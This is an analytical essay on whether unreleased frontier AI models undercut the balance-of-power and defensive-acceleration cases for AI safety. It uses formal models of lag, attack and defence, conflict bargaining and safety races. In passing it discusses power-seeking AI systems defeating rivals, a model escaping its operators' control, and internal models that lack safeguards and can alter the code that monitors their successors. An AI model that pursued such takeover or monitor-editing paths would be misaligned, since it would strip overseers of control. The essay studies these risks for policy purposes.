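# Unreleased AI models and the balance-of-power case for AI safety

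## The balance-of-power argument and the objection from unreleased models

AI safety is the study of how to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether people misuse it or it acts against its operators' wishes. A handful of companies, which people in the field call labs, build the most capable systems. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A lab trains a model and uses it internally, then usually sells access to it or releases it for download some months later.

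The best AI system in existence is often not on the market. A laboratory's internal frontier is the most capable system it has and can use, released or not. The public frontier is the most capable system that anyone can buy or download. Some people are optimistic about AI risk because they expect many strong systems to keep one another in check, and expect the people who defend computer networks or public health to have strong AI too. Critics reply that these defenders work with the public frontier, while the strongest systems remain unreleased inside a few companies.

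### Two optimistic arguments

According to the balance-of-power argument, no AI system or owner can dominate, because others of similar strength would resist. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave a well-known version in March 2024 (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He expected machine intelligence to improve gradually, with no single day when somebody switches on a superintelligence. He also expected many groups to be developing AI at once, and some of them to build systems that are both capable and controllable. If another group's system went wrong, people could use the good ones against it: "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". LeCun applied the same reasoning to propaganda. A hostile government's persuasive chatbot would first have to get past each citizen's own AI assistant, which would block its messages the way a spam filter blocks junk mail.

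In August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the idea a company philosophy in *The Future is for Everyone*, naming balance of power as the foundation of safety. In a thought experiment, he argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would work better than they do now. Likewise, he said, a single owner of superhuman hacking skill could break into almost anything, but if everyone had that skill, people would use it to repair every system.

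The other argument concerns AI-enabled defence, the use of AI to find and repair weaknesses faster than attackers exploit them. Its best-known programme is d/acc, which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "acc" is short for acceleration and the "d" stands for defensive, though Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes Buterin as also allowing "decentralized" and "differential". Buterin argues that technologies differ in direction as well as in speed, and that the pursuit of profit will not by itself select the protective ones. He therefore wants people to choose to speed up physical defences, defences against disease, secure software and cryptography, and tools against false information. The aim is to shift the offence-defence balance, the effort an attack takes compared with the effort needed to stop it, towards defence.

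D/acc also has a political side. Buterin objected to plans for saving the world that give a small group "extreme and opaque power". He ran polls asking whether, if a technology were too dangerous for general use, people would rather have one party monopolise it or have everyone wait ten years. Large majorities chose to wait, on three platforms and with three different candidates for the monopolist.

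### The premise both arguments need

Both arguments assume that defenders hold systems close in strength to the leader's. LeCun said as much in passing: some people will use AI to cause harm, but they will not have "superior technology to the good people". Zuckerberg made it an explicit condition in a 2024 letter on open-source AI, which Time quoted. Governments and institutions would be able to check bad actors "as long as everyone has access to similar generations of models". (A model generation is the step from one major model of a laboratory to its next, such as Anthropic's from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview.)

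AI-enabled defence depends on a looser form of the premise than the balance of power does. A defender can manage with a weaker model if stopping an attack takes far fewer resources than mounting it, but even an equal model may not be enough if attacks take few resources to mount.

LeCun based the premise on the spread of knowledge. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that others had reproduced AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, within three months, and that engineers take what they know with them when they change employers. Knowing that something is possible also makes it worth a rival's money to try. But he said rivals know it is possible "because it's deployed", and they have no such proof for a model that nobody outside its developer has seen.

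Buterin has doubts about the premise as well. In a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he described "polytheistic AI", a world with an AI for every country and perhaps for every company and person, in which no single actor can take over. He said this is clearly better than one central AI by any political theory based on past experience, but he thought it could easily prove unstable. A small lead widens if AI systems grow faster than exponentially, whereas the ratios between them stay fixed if they all grow exponentially.

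A follower's lag is how much later it reaches a given capability than the leader. If strength doubles every six months and the lag is three months, the leader is always about 1.4 times as strong as the follower. If progress speeds up until strength doubles every month, the same lag leaves the leader eight times as strong. In Buterin's worst case, one actor discovers a sudden improvement, such as a hundredfold gain in computing power, and uses it to find the next improvement before anyone else. That would lead to a unipolar outcome, in which one actor can overrule all others, instead of the multipolar outcome the optimists hope for, in which several powerful actors persist.

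"Multipolar" can mean different things. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Beren, 2026) distinguishes an oligopoly of a few competing AIs from a "fully diluted" world of almost infinitely many. LeCun and Zuckerberg have something like the diluted world in mind. If the balance of power depends on unreleased models, an oligopoly is the most multipolar outcome anyone can expect.

### The objection

Set out in steps, the objection runs:

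1. A balance of power holds only while those who would have to resist have systems close in strength to the strongest system in use.
2. The strongest system in use is, most of the time, an unreleased model inside a laboratory.
3. Most of those who would have to resist, among them network defenders, regulators and the public, have only the public frontier.
4. The distance between the internal and the public frontier is, at least at times, large enough to decide a contest.
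5. Neither the internal models of rival laboratories nor any arrangement for sharing or disclosure makes up the difference.
6. Therefore, at those times, no balance of power restrains whoever controls the strongest unreleased model, or the model itself if nobody controls it.

Someone other than the company that built a model could come to control it. Delaney and Acharya (2025) point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that a foreign state that wants to match the leader, rather than trail it by some months, has to steal an internal model soon after training. They could not say how well each laboratory guards against such theft. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with the second of five security levels in a framework from RAND, a US research organisation; the fifth is meant to withstand the world's most elite attackers. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access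 to at least 52 internal models of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

The objection has two versions, which people often conflate. One is that the public frontier lags behind the leader, and the other is that nobody outside knows by how much. Here, "hidden frontier" means the part of the internal frontier that outsiders can neither use nor examine.

The public may know about an AI model long before it can use it, or may not know that the model exists. In the summer of 2025, the public knew that OpenAI had a model with gold-medal results on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and that the company would not release it for months. Outsiders could therefore prepare for such a model before they had access to it. They did not have that chance with an earlier model at Anthropic. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study by Apollo Research, which tests AI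 systems for deceptive behaviour, reports that an Anthropic employee later told a journalist the company had a model "as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022", half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

A defender who knows that attackers will have some new ability in four months can spend that time on repairs. If the lead is unknown, defenders cannot plan this way, and no one can tell whether a balance exists. The lag and the ignorance call for different remedies. Early access, which lets chosen governments or defenders use a model before general release, shortens the lag for those who get it. A disclosure duty, a legal obligation to tell a regulator or the public about an unreleased model, reduces ignorance but does not shorten the lag.

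Zuckerberg accepts much of this objection. His essay for Meta describes laboratories "training powerful models and keeping them for themselves" as the most dangerous scenario, and he concedes that a self-improving system running on a fraction of the world's computing power could outweigh everyone else combined. His balance of power therefore depends on laboratories releasing their models, and it offers no reassurance if they don't. Meta's own practice is only a partial guide, since the open-weight model it published with the essay, Muse Glimmer, was smaller than its rivals' leading models, according to Reuters. Platformer, a technology newsletter, objected instead that Zuckerberg treats safety as a matter of who holds the systems and neglects whether anyone can control them.

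### From training to release

Engineers train a model on a large cluster of chips and save intermediate copies, called checkpoints, during the run. At this stage, hardly anyone outside the training and testing teams has a use for them. Zuckerberg proposes that laboratories give these checkpoints to the government so that engineers can start securing critical systems before training ends. Further training then makes the raw model follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Researchers also work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with every request, including harmful ones, and are not released to the public.

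Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or instead of release. Stix and colleagues define it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". It can start before safety training is finished. Access may extend to the whole company and possibly its contractors, or be limited to selected teams, a few leaders or, in the extreme case, the chief executive alone. Other AI systems may also use the model. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it.

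After that the laboratory may give limited access to chosen outsiders, such as hired testers who try to provoke failures, government evaluators or early customers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models for national security risks at this stage. The public can use the model only after general release, through an app or a paid connection, or by downloading it if the laboratory publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The public frontier moves on the day of release, when the laboratory is often well into work on a successor.

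Some models are never released. Safe Superintelligence says it plans to offer a single product, a safe superintelligence. Stix and colleagues think the company will very likely keep every earlier system to itself.

### Why a laboratory holds a model back

Safety tests, capability measurements and corrections take months, and Delaney and Acharya welcome this part of the delay. The cost of running a model can also delay its release, because chips that serve customers are not available for research. This was a weak reason to delay a chatbot. Stix and colleagues cite estimates that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train but only a few cents per query to run. It is a stronger reason for systems that work for hours on one task. Developers may also delay a release because the model could be dangerous. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a speech generator, in late 2022 and kept it from the public until early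 2024, using the time for research on safeguards.

Another motive for withholding a model is advantage over rivals, who can copy or fine-tune it once it is out. Fortune (2025) gave this as a reason most laboratories keep their models private. Delaney and Acharya add that few companies would want to sell their competitors a model able to do AI research. This motive strengthens as models improve, whereas testing delays a release only until the tests are finished. But companies also make money by releasing models. Customers want the best model available, and Zuckerberg calls even a two-month lead incredibly valuable. Stix and colleagues suspected in 2025 that this revenue would come to look small compared with the gains from internal use, but laboratories have kept releasing strong models since then.

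Some people want laboratories to withhold models for the sake of safety. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, disagrees with the blogger Scott Alexander about "plan C", under which safety-minded companies build very powerful AI with as long a lead as possible, work on making it safe, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to overtake them. Buterin regards this as functionally the same as openly racing for dominance, since in both cases a group that trusts itself accelerates to stay ahead of people it does not trust. Plan C also requires companies' internal models to be far ahead of publicly available ones, so its supporters must rely on something other than a balance of power with the public for safety.

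### Three features of internal deployment

The internal model may differ from the released one in ways other than being newer. Stix and colleagues describe three features of internal deployment, but warn that much of their description is inference because laboratories publish so little.

An internal model may have weaker safeguards than a released one. Filters and refusals make a model less capable, and a company has less reason to use them on a model without customers. An internal model may also have permissions that customers' copies lack, such as the right to read and change the code that trains or monitors its successor.

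Insiders with access to an unreleased model may be able to rewrite its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every request). An employee could in principle tell the model to always act in that employee's interest. Restricting access to fewer people makes careless use less likely, but it also leaves fewer people to notice abuse.

Privileged uses of an unreleased model range from answering staff questions to replacing entire teams. The most valuable is AI research, which gives the objection most of its force. If an unreleased model speeds up work on the next one, the leader's progress accelerates while the followers' does not, and Buterin expected small leads to widen under that condition.

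### Four questions

Whether the objection succeeds depends partly on the size of the gap between unreleased and released models. The six-month gap for GPT-4 is only one data point, from 2023. The gap may be wider or narrower now, and it may differ between hacking, biology and AI research.

The objection also depends on how much a lead in time helps in a contest. One model generation might turn a hopeless attack into an easy one, or it might add only a few per cent to the attacker's success rate because the outcome still depends mostly on patches, passwords and human guards. Buterin's dispute with *AI 2027* is largely about this question.

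Rival laboratories' internal models could make up for the public's lack of access to the best models. If several laboratories are within weeks of one another, none can easily overrule the others, even if none has released its best models. This balance would protect the laboratories first, and the public only to the extent that some laboratory, or a government with power over it, had reason to act on the public's behalf. Laboratories that cannot see each other's models may also misjudge how strong those models are.

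Last, early access or disclosure might close enough of the gap. Delaney and Acharya call the months between internal use and release a possible "adaptation buffer", in which security firms could use the newest models to repair software before attackers get comparable ones. On that view, a delay before release helps defenders, provided the laboratory gives them access, they can repair software fast enough, and no attacker obtains the model first.

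## Formal models of lag, attack and defence

The time between internal use and release helps defenders only if they finish their repairs before an attack arrives. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a model for comparing these durations. They wrote it for contests between AI systems with their own goals, but with some adjustment the arithmetic also fits laboratories and network defenders. They ask how likely a unipolar outcome is once at least one AI system plans strategically and seeks power.

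They tentatively prefer a multipolar outcome. Suppose each powerful system has a one in ten chance of sharing human values. If one system defeats all the rest, there is a one in ten chance that it shares those values. If many survive, about a tenth of them will share those values, and people can also join coalitions, as small states do. They accept that persistent fighting among the survivors could reverse this judgement, because humans might be among the casualties.

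### The race between attack and defence

The Lag-Attack-Defence model has four quantities, all of them durations:

- Takeoff time (TT) runs from the moment a system comes into existence until it acts autonomously and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- Lag time (LT) runs from the start of the first system's takeoff to the start of the second's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long a system needs, after takeoff, to plan and execute an attack.
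- Defence time (DT) is how long a system needs, after takeoff, to plan and execute a defence.

By definition, an attack permanently disempowers any target that has not finished its defence, and a finished defence always holds. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call a system "released" once it pursues its goals autonomously. A model that does so inside a laboratory therefore counts as released, even if no customer has ever used it.

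The first system can attack TT + AT after its takeoff begins. The second starts later by the lag, so its defence is ready after LT + TT + DT. The attack comes first if

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT.

Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it cancels:

**AT < LT + DT**

The leader wins if its attack takes less time than the lag plus the defence. A longer takeoff delays both systems equally, so it doesn't affect who wins. A defender that works exactly as fast as the attacker still loses because it started later.

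Since nobody knows these durations, the paper uses probabilities. The lag, the attack time and the defence time can be ordered by length in six ways. In four of them, either the lag or the defence time alone is longer than the attack time, so the leader is certain to win. In the other two, the attack time is the longest, and the leader wins only if the lag and the defence time add up to more. In the paper's example, someone expects a lag of months, attacks and defences that take days, and defences that take about half as long as attacks. For this person, the four orders in which the leader must win have a combined probability of 0.92. The leader's overall chance of winning is at least that high, since it may also win in some of the remaining cases.

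If each duration is normally distributed, one can calculate the leader's probability of winning. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two cases without naming a unit of time, which is assumed here to be days. If the lag averages 60 days, the attack 6 and the defence 3, the leader almost certainly wins. If the lag averages 15 days, the attack 30 and the defence 3, the leader's probability of winning is about 0.003. In the second case, the lag and the defence together average 12 days less than the attack, and random variation rarely makes up the difference because the assumed standard deviations are only one to three days.

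None of these figures is a forecast, but the authors argue provisionally that the real durations favour the leader. They cite cybersecurity research in which attackers have the easier task, at least when neither side invests much. They expect the lag to be short if many projects compete, and long if capabilities grow in unpredictable jumps.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. These numbers and the lags below are illustrative; real periods of internal use vary. Days count from when the laboratory with the strongest model can begin preparing an attack.

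| Defender | Lag (days) | Defence time (days) | Defence ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival laboratory | 15 | 3 | Day 18 | Safe |
| Defender who waits for release | 42 | 3 | Day 45 | Too late |
| Same defender with early access | 20 | 3 | Day 23 | Safe |
| Same defender, no early access, instant defence | 42 | 0 | Day 42 | Too late |
| Rival laboratory with slow repairs | 15 | 20 | Day 35 | Too late |

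The limit here is 30 days, so the rival laboratory is safe at 18 days, but a defender who waits for release is not safe at 45. Early access reduces the lag, but in this case it helps only if it brings the lag below 27 days. Giving defenders the model a week before release would leave them at day 38, which is still too late.

Standing defences, such as network monitoring and a practised routine for installing patches, reduce the defence time. They could protect the rival laboratory with slow repairs, but not the defender who waits 42 days. Even if they cut that defender's defence time to zero, the lag alone is longer than the attack. It must either finish its repairs with older tools at least 12 days before the new model is released, or make its systems so hard to attack that the attacker needs more than 45 days. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend a "defense head start" of this kind, in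 which engineers find and patch weaknesses in advance, possibly with automated tools.

They also show why a fixed lag can become more dangerous as AI improves. In one of their examples, the attack takes 100 days, the defence 50 and the lag 51, so the leader wins by one day. If scarce resources make both attack and defence take half as long again, the attack takes 150 days and the defence is ready in time, after 126. Better AI would have the opposite effect. If it halves the attack and defence times in the table, the attack takes 15 days and the rival laboratory is ready only after 16.5, so it loses with the same 15-day lag that was harmless before. Only a shorter lag could offset this, for instance if the same AI helps followers catch up.

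The paper warns against applying the model to conflicts between AI systems and humanity, because lag and takeoff have no natural meaning for human actors. When people defend themselves with AI, however, lag can mean the wait for a model as strong as the attacker's. Takeoff time no longer cancels as neatly, because researchers at a laboratory can use a new model on its first day, while a hospital has to buy it, connect it to its systems and train staff. In the table, the hospital's extra weeks would count as defence time.

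### When the assumptions loosen

In the simple model the leader attacks automatically. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein next let each system choose whatever has the highest expected utility. The leader then compares the value of winning and the value of a failed attack, each weighted by its probability, with the value of leaving the other system alone. A little algebra gives the chance of success above which an attack pays:

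(value of not attacking − value of failure) ÷ (value of victory − value of failure)

Suppose victory is worth 100 to the leader, peace 10 and failure 0 (again, invented numbers). Attacking then has a higher expected value than peace if its chance of success exceeds 10 per cent. If retaliation or lost trade lowers the value of failure to −200, the threshold rises to 70 per cent. The paper describes measures of this kind as more feasible than changing the lag, attack time or defence time directly. It also suggests designing AI systems that gain less from winning, for example because they care little about the distant future.

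The follower's choice is easier because being attacked without a defence is as bad as trying to defend and failing. The follower should therefore defend whenever it has any real chance of finishing in time.

If the follower can also attack, it faces a harder condition than the leader. Its attack on a defending leader succeeds only if AT + LT < DT, because the lag now counts against the attacker. It also risks being attacked first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that letting both sides attack changes little.

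Uncertainty about who is ahead has a larger effect. A system that may be the follower has less reason to expect victory and more reason to fear an attack, so it leans towards defence. The paper therefore recommends giving AI systems less information about one another's capabilities. This result assumes that rivals cannot bargain. When they can, ignorance about strength is a standard cause of war, and hidden models may lead rivals to misjudge one another. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a bargaining model of conflict between AI and humans, and treats the difficulty of measuring AI capabilities as a source of danger.

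With more than two systems, a leader must defeat every rival to dominate, and the inequality must hold for each of them. The leader also has to divide its resources, which lengthens each attack. Rivals that are built differently have different weaknesses, so they take even longer to defeat.

In the illustration, one rival laboratory 15 days behind is enough to prevent a unipolar outcome. That rival's presence does not help the defender who waits until day 42, because a completed defence protects only the system that built it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that more projects mean shorter lags, but also make it harder for humanity to refrain from building dangerous systems, or to find and disable them.

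### Lag compared with the speed of takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier compared the lag with the speed of takeoff. He asked when a project would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. According to Katja Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), this depends mainly on the capability gap between the leader and the next project, which a faster takeoff widens. Leading projects in past technology races were a few months to a few years ahead. If AI went from roughly human level to superintelligence in days or weeks, the leader would finish before anyone else began, but if it took decades, several projects would make the transition together.

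Bostrom's intermediate case, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote, is the most relevant to unreleased models. Takeoff lasts a year, and the second project is six months behind. Progress is slow for the first nine months, until the AI does most of the work of improving itself. The leader then reaches superintelligence in three more months, in month 12, while the follower does not begin rapid self-improvement until month 15. Bostrom thinks this six-month lead would give the leader a decisive advantage.

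Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein disagree. In their model, neither the length nor the shape of takeoff matters, because a finished defence always holds, however strong the attacker has become. They acknowledge that this conclusion fails if relative strength affects the chance of victory, as it does in a formula they mention from the economics of conflict. In its simplest form, the leader's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the combined strength of both sides. In the earlier example of a three-month lag, a leader 1.4 times as strong as its rival (the slower case) would win about 59 per cent of the time, and one eight times as strong (the faster case) about 89 per cent. The speed of progress therefore matters under this formula.

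The Lag-Attack-Defence model fits software flaws that a company has already repaired, because a stronger attacker gains nothing from knowing about them. Bostrom's account is closer to the truth if a stronger attacker keeps finding flaws that the defender could not have found.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to extend Bostrom's conclusion to slow takeoffs, arguing from historical analogies that a project could win even then. He later added a note that the argument "made a big mistake", so it lends the objection little support.

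### When both sides invest more

Optimists about AI-enabled defence can point to a result that does not involve lag at all. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts. One of their models concerns zero-days, software flaws that the developers and users do not yet know about. A system contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender D, each at random, and the defender repairs everything it finds. As long as neither number exceeds N, the attacker can expect to keep

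A × (N − D) ÷ N

usable flaws. With ten flaws in total, if each side finds one, the attacker keeps 0.9 on average, since the two will rarely find the same one. If each finds five, the attacker keeps 2.5. If each finds eight, it keeps 1.6, and if each finds all ten, it keeps none. Equal investment thus favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasion. A small defending army leaves gaps in its line where the attacker can concentrate its forces, but a large enough army can hold the whole front. The outcome depends on saturation, the point at which the defender covers every possible route of attack. Defenders do not always reach it. In missile defence, each interceptor has some chance of missing, and interceptors get in one another's way when there are too many. If an interceptor stops its target 80 per cent of the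 time and each missile faces one interceptor, on average two missiles in ten get through, and twenty in a hundred, so more investment on both sides helps the attacker.

Garfinkel and Dafoe thought software security would decisively favour defence in the long run if automated tools found most flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. They were less sure about the short run. More effort to find flaws might help attackers at first, but automated tools might also lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help the defender.

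An unreleased model threatens this result in a way they did not consider. Suppose the public model can find only six of the ten flaws, however long it searches, while the unreleased model can find all ten. The defender repairs six, and the attacker can still use the other four, however much the defender spends on the public model. The favourable long-run result therefore requires defenders' tools to be able to find nearly everything the attacker's can, at least by the time it matters. If the public model can find all ten flaws but needs more computing time, defenders can compensate by paying for that time.

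The model also covers only a single round and includes no dates, so it does not show whether defenders reach saturation before an attack. Some writers also doubt that a technology has a fixed balance between attack and defence. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, a critique of defensive acceleration, points out that even anti-missile systems can be destabilising, and puts more weight on statecraft than on inventing the right tools. It still describes some defensive acceleration as very promising, especially in biotechnology.

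### Which assumptions the objection needs

The objection from unreleased models can be about damage or dominance. The damage claim is that, for some weeks or months, whoever controls the strongest model could launch a serious attack that most defenders could not stop. The dominance claim is that this actor could overrule everyone else permanently, which requires much more of the Lag-Attack-Defence model to be true.

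Among other things, it requires that a single attack be decisive. Real attacks on computer networks usually reach some victims before others, and the later victims can learn from what happened to the first. They can install a patch that somebody else has written without having the attacker's model. A series of limited attacks can still do great damage without making the attacker permanently dominant.

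Dominance also requires that the victims cannot retaliate by other means, and nuclear-armed states can. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival noticed and intervened, partly because states can keep their command systems physically disconnected from outside networks. The security researcher Sam Winter-Levy told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that missile submarines are especially hard to find. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles and seawater blocks radar, and software alone does not remove either obstacle.

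A lagging state might also act before the leader is ready. Under the proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), states threaten to attack a rival's AI project if it comes too close to superintelligence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticises MAIM and argues for mutual restraint and resilience instead. A state can respond only to a project it knows about. IAPS expects that a takeoff lasting months or years would give China time to notice, but concedes that a jump in capability could take it by surprise.

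The threat of retaliation protects states better than it protects the public. A hospital or a water company has no deterrent of its own and has to rely on its government to identify the attacker. The threat also does little to deter a model that has escaped its operators' control and has no goal of protecting the country it came from. The claim about damage therefore holds even if nuclear deterrence works perfectly.

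The need for physical resources is a further obstacle to dominance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein convert computing power and materials into time, so an attack that requires factories or an army has a long attack time. If it took 300 days, the defender in the table would have 258 days left after release. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed an opposing view to Grace's guide, argued that a small group with better technology normally falls behind the rest of the world because it is so much smaller. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Leading laboratories now spend far more than that, but by the same reasoning even a team with a hundred billion dollars would need a hundredfold increase, which is still large. Christiano also expected the owners of a new technology to sell it, since it is worth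 more when more people use it. Hacking needs comparatively few physical resources, so his argument applies much less to the claim about damage.

Both claims assume that defenders cannot do the necessary work until they have a model about as strong as the attacker's. In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, the defender starts this work only after its own takeoff is complete. In practice, defenders can isolate critical machines, delete old software and search for flaws with the models they already have. A lag of many weeks may be tolerable if that work stops most of what an unreleased model could attempt. But even a short lag is dangerous if the unreleased model finds ways in that weaker models miss however much is spent on running them, because the defenders' preparations would not cover those attacks.

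## Formal models of rivals who cannot see each other's strength

The lag inequality shows who would win if the leader attacked, but whether the leader attacks depends on what it believes. A defender's strength deters only rivals who know about it. Suppose two laboratories have equally strong unreleased models and each thinks it is a year ahead. Neither could defeat the other, but each may act as if it could. A balance of power therefore also requires rivals to know roughly how close in strength they are.

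### Conflicts that neither side wants

War destroys lives and wealth, so whatever its outcome, both sides would have done better to agree on that outcome without fighting. Fearon (1995) asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* what stops rational leaders from reaching such an agreement.

In his example, two states have to divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each side on average, so both prefer any split that gives each at least $31. But if each side is certain that it would win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 gives both that much.

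Smaller errors can also rule out a deal. If each side puts its own chance of winning at 60 per cent, each wants at least $40, so several peaceful splits remain. At 70 per cent, only an even split is acceptable to both, and above 70 per cent no split is. If war costs each side only $5, estimates of 56 per cent are enough to prevent agreement. Attacks on computer networks can cost the attacker far less than an invasion, so smaller misjudgements could prevent agreement there.

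Rational leaders would realise that two such estimates cannot both be right, and could compare what they know. Fearon argues that they often don't because each side has a motive to mislead. A state may exaggerate its strength to get better terms, or hide it so that the enemy does not prepare. Each side therefore has reason to disbelieve the other.

The main example in James Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could win and refused to compromise. Japan's chief of staff gave his country a fifty-fifty chance of winning if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe them if they had said so, and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it. An AI laboratory would have a similar problem.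 To prove that its unreleased model could break into a rival's network, it would have to reveal the flaws the model had found, and the rival would repair them. Releasing a model is more convincing than making claims about an unreleased one, but it proves only that the laboratory is at least as capable as the released model shows.

Rivals who know each other's strength may still fight if they cannot commit to a deal. Suppose they divide $100 in each of three years, war again costs each side $20, and the winner takes everything from then on. The odds are even this year, but next year one side will have a new AI system that raises its chance of winning to 90 per cent. War now is worth $130 to the other side (half of $300, minus $20). If it waits, it gets at most $100 this year and nothing afterwards, because war next year would be worth $0 to it (10 per cent of the remaining $200, minus $20)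 and it would have to accept any terms. It therefore attacks now. Both sides would rather share the $300 equally, but the side gaining the AI system cannot commit to keep sharing once it is stronger.

The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both mechanisms to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and considers the commitment problem more important. If that is right, a state that shows a rival its progress could either prevent an attack or provoke one.

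### Why knowing a rival's strength can increase risk

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found another way information can do harm. Unlike Fearon's model of deliberate attacks, theirs concerns accidents during a race.

In one model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

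Suppose everyone's capability is public, enmity is 1, and the leader is 0.3 ahead of the runner-up. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the runner-up could overtake it by choosing slightly less than 0.5, and would prefer that to losing. The leader can prevent this only by reducing its own safety level to 0.3, where the runner-up could not overtake it even with a safety level of zero. The probability of disaster is then 70 per cent. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, the same lead would allow a safety level of 0.6.

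If each team knows only its own capability, it has to guess whether it is ahead. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each chooses a safety level of half its capability. Two strong teams, both with a capability of 1.8, would choose 0.9, which leaves a 10 per cent risk of disaster. If they could see that they were equally capable, each would keep taking fewer precautions than the other until none were left. But if one team had a capability of 1.8 and the other only 0.4, openness would help, because the leader could see that it would stay ahead even if it took every precaution.

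Averaged over all the capabilities that chance might assign, the model gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A µ of 2 means that the strongest possible team is ahead of the weakest by twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. Complete ignorance is the safest condition, but real laboratories test their own models, so the last two columns matter most. Publicity increases the risk in the first row but reduces it in the third, where enmity is lower and recklessness counts for more than skill. Going from two teams to five raises the risk more than publicity does in any row. This counts against the hope that many competing laboratories will keep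 one another in check, although Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can reduce the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability.

### When openness makes a race safer

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. A parameter they call decisiveness, *m*, determines how much a lead is worth:

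chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*m* × A's lead in score))

If A leads by 0.1, it wins about 65 per cent of the time when *m* is 6 and about 99 per cent when *m* is 50.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when decisiveness, *m*, is above about 6, and less dangerous when it is below. In a decisive race, two states that know they are equally capable can each gain a lot from a small cut in safety. When luck matters more, cutting safety gains them little, and they soon return to safer choices. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly, because the weak ones still suspect they are behind and take risks to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in a new field, where nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end of a race.

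They illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Khrushchev had the motive to exaggerate that Fearon describes, and true information might have prevented the build-up. But the launch of Sputnik in 1957 accurately showed the United States that a close rival was ahead in space, and that also started a race. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its rivals to build their own. These cases fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, so they are weak evidence that it is correct.

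Emery-Xu and colleagues first assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, but they also consider races in which the loser's tests are dangerous too. Each state then invests less in safety, because part of the benefit goes to its rival. This version better fits AI laboratories, which all run their own unreleased models. The size of the gap between rivals also matters. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is far behind holds back from a risky technology until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in a related model by Stafford and others, a wider gap increases the risk when enmity is high. Learning that it is far behind may therefore make a laggard more cautious if hostility is moderate, but more willing to take risks if hostility is intense.

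### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose MAIM, in which states deter rivals by threatening their AI projects. They argue that no major power would wait for a rival to gain complete dominance, or to lose control of its AI in the attempt. They describe responses that escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, physical attacks, and finally wider hostilities. If each state expects these responses, none should try to dominate.

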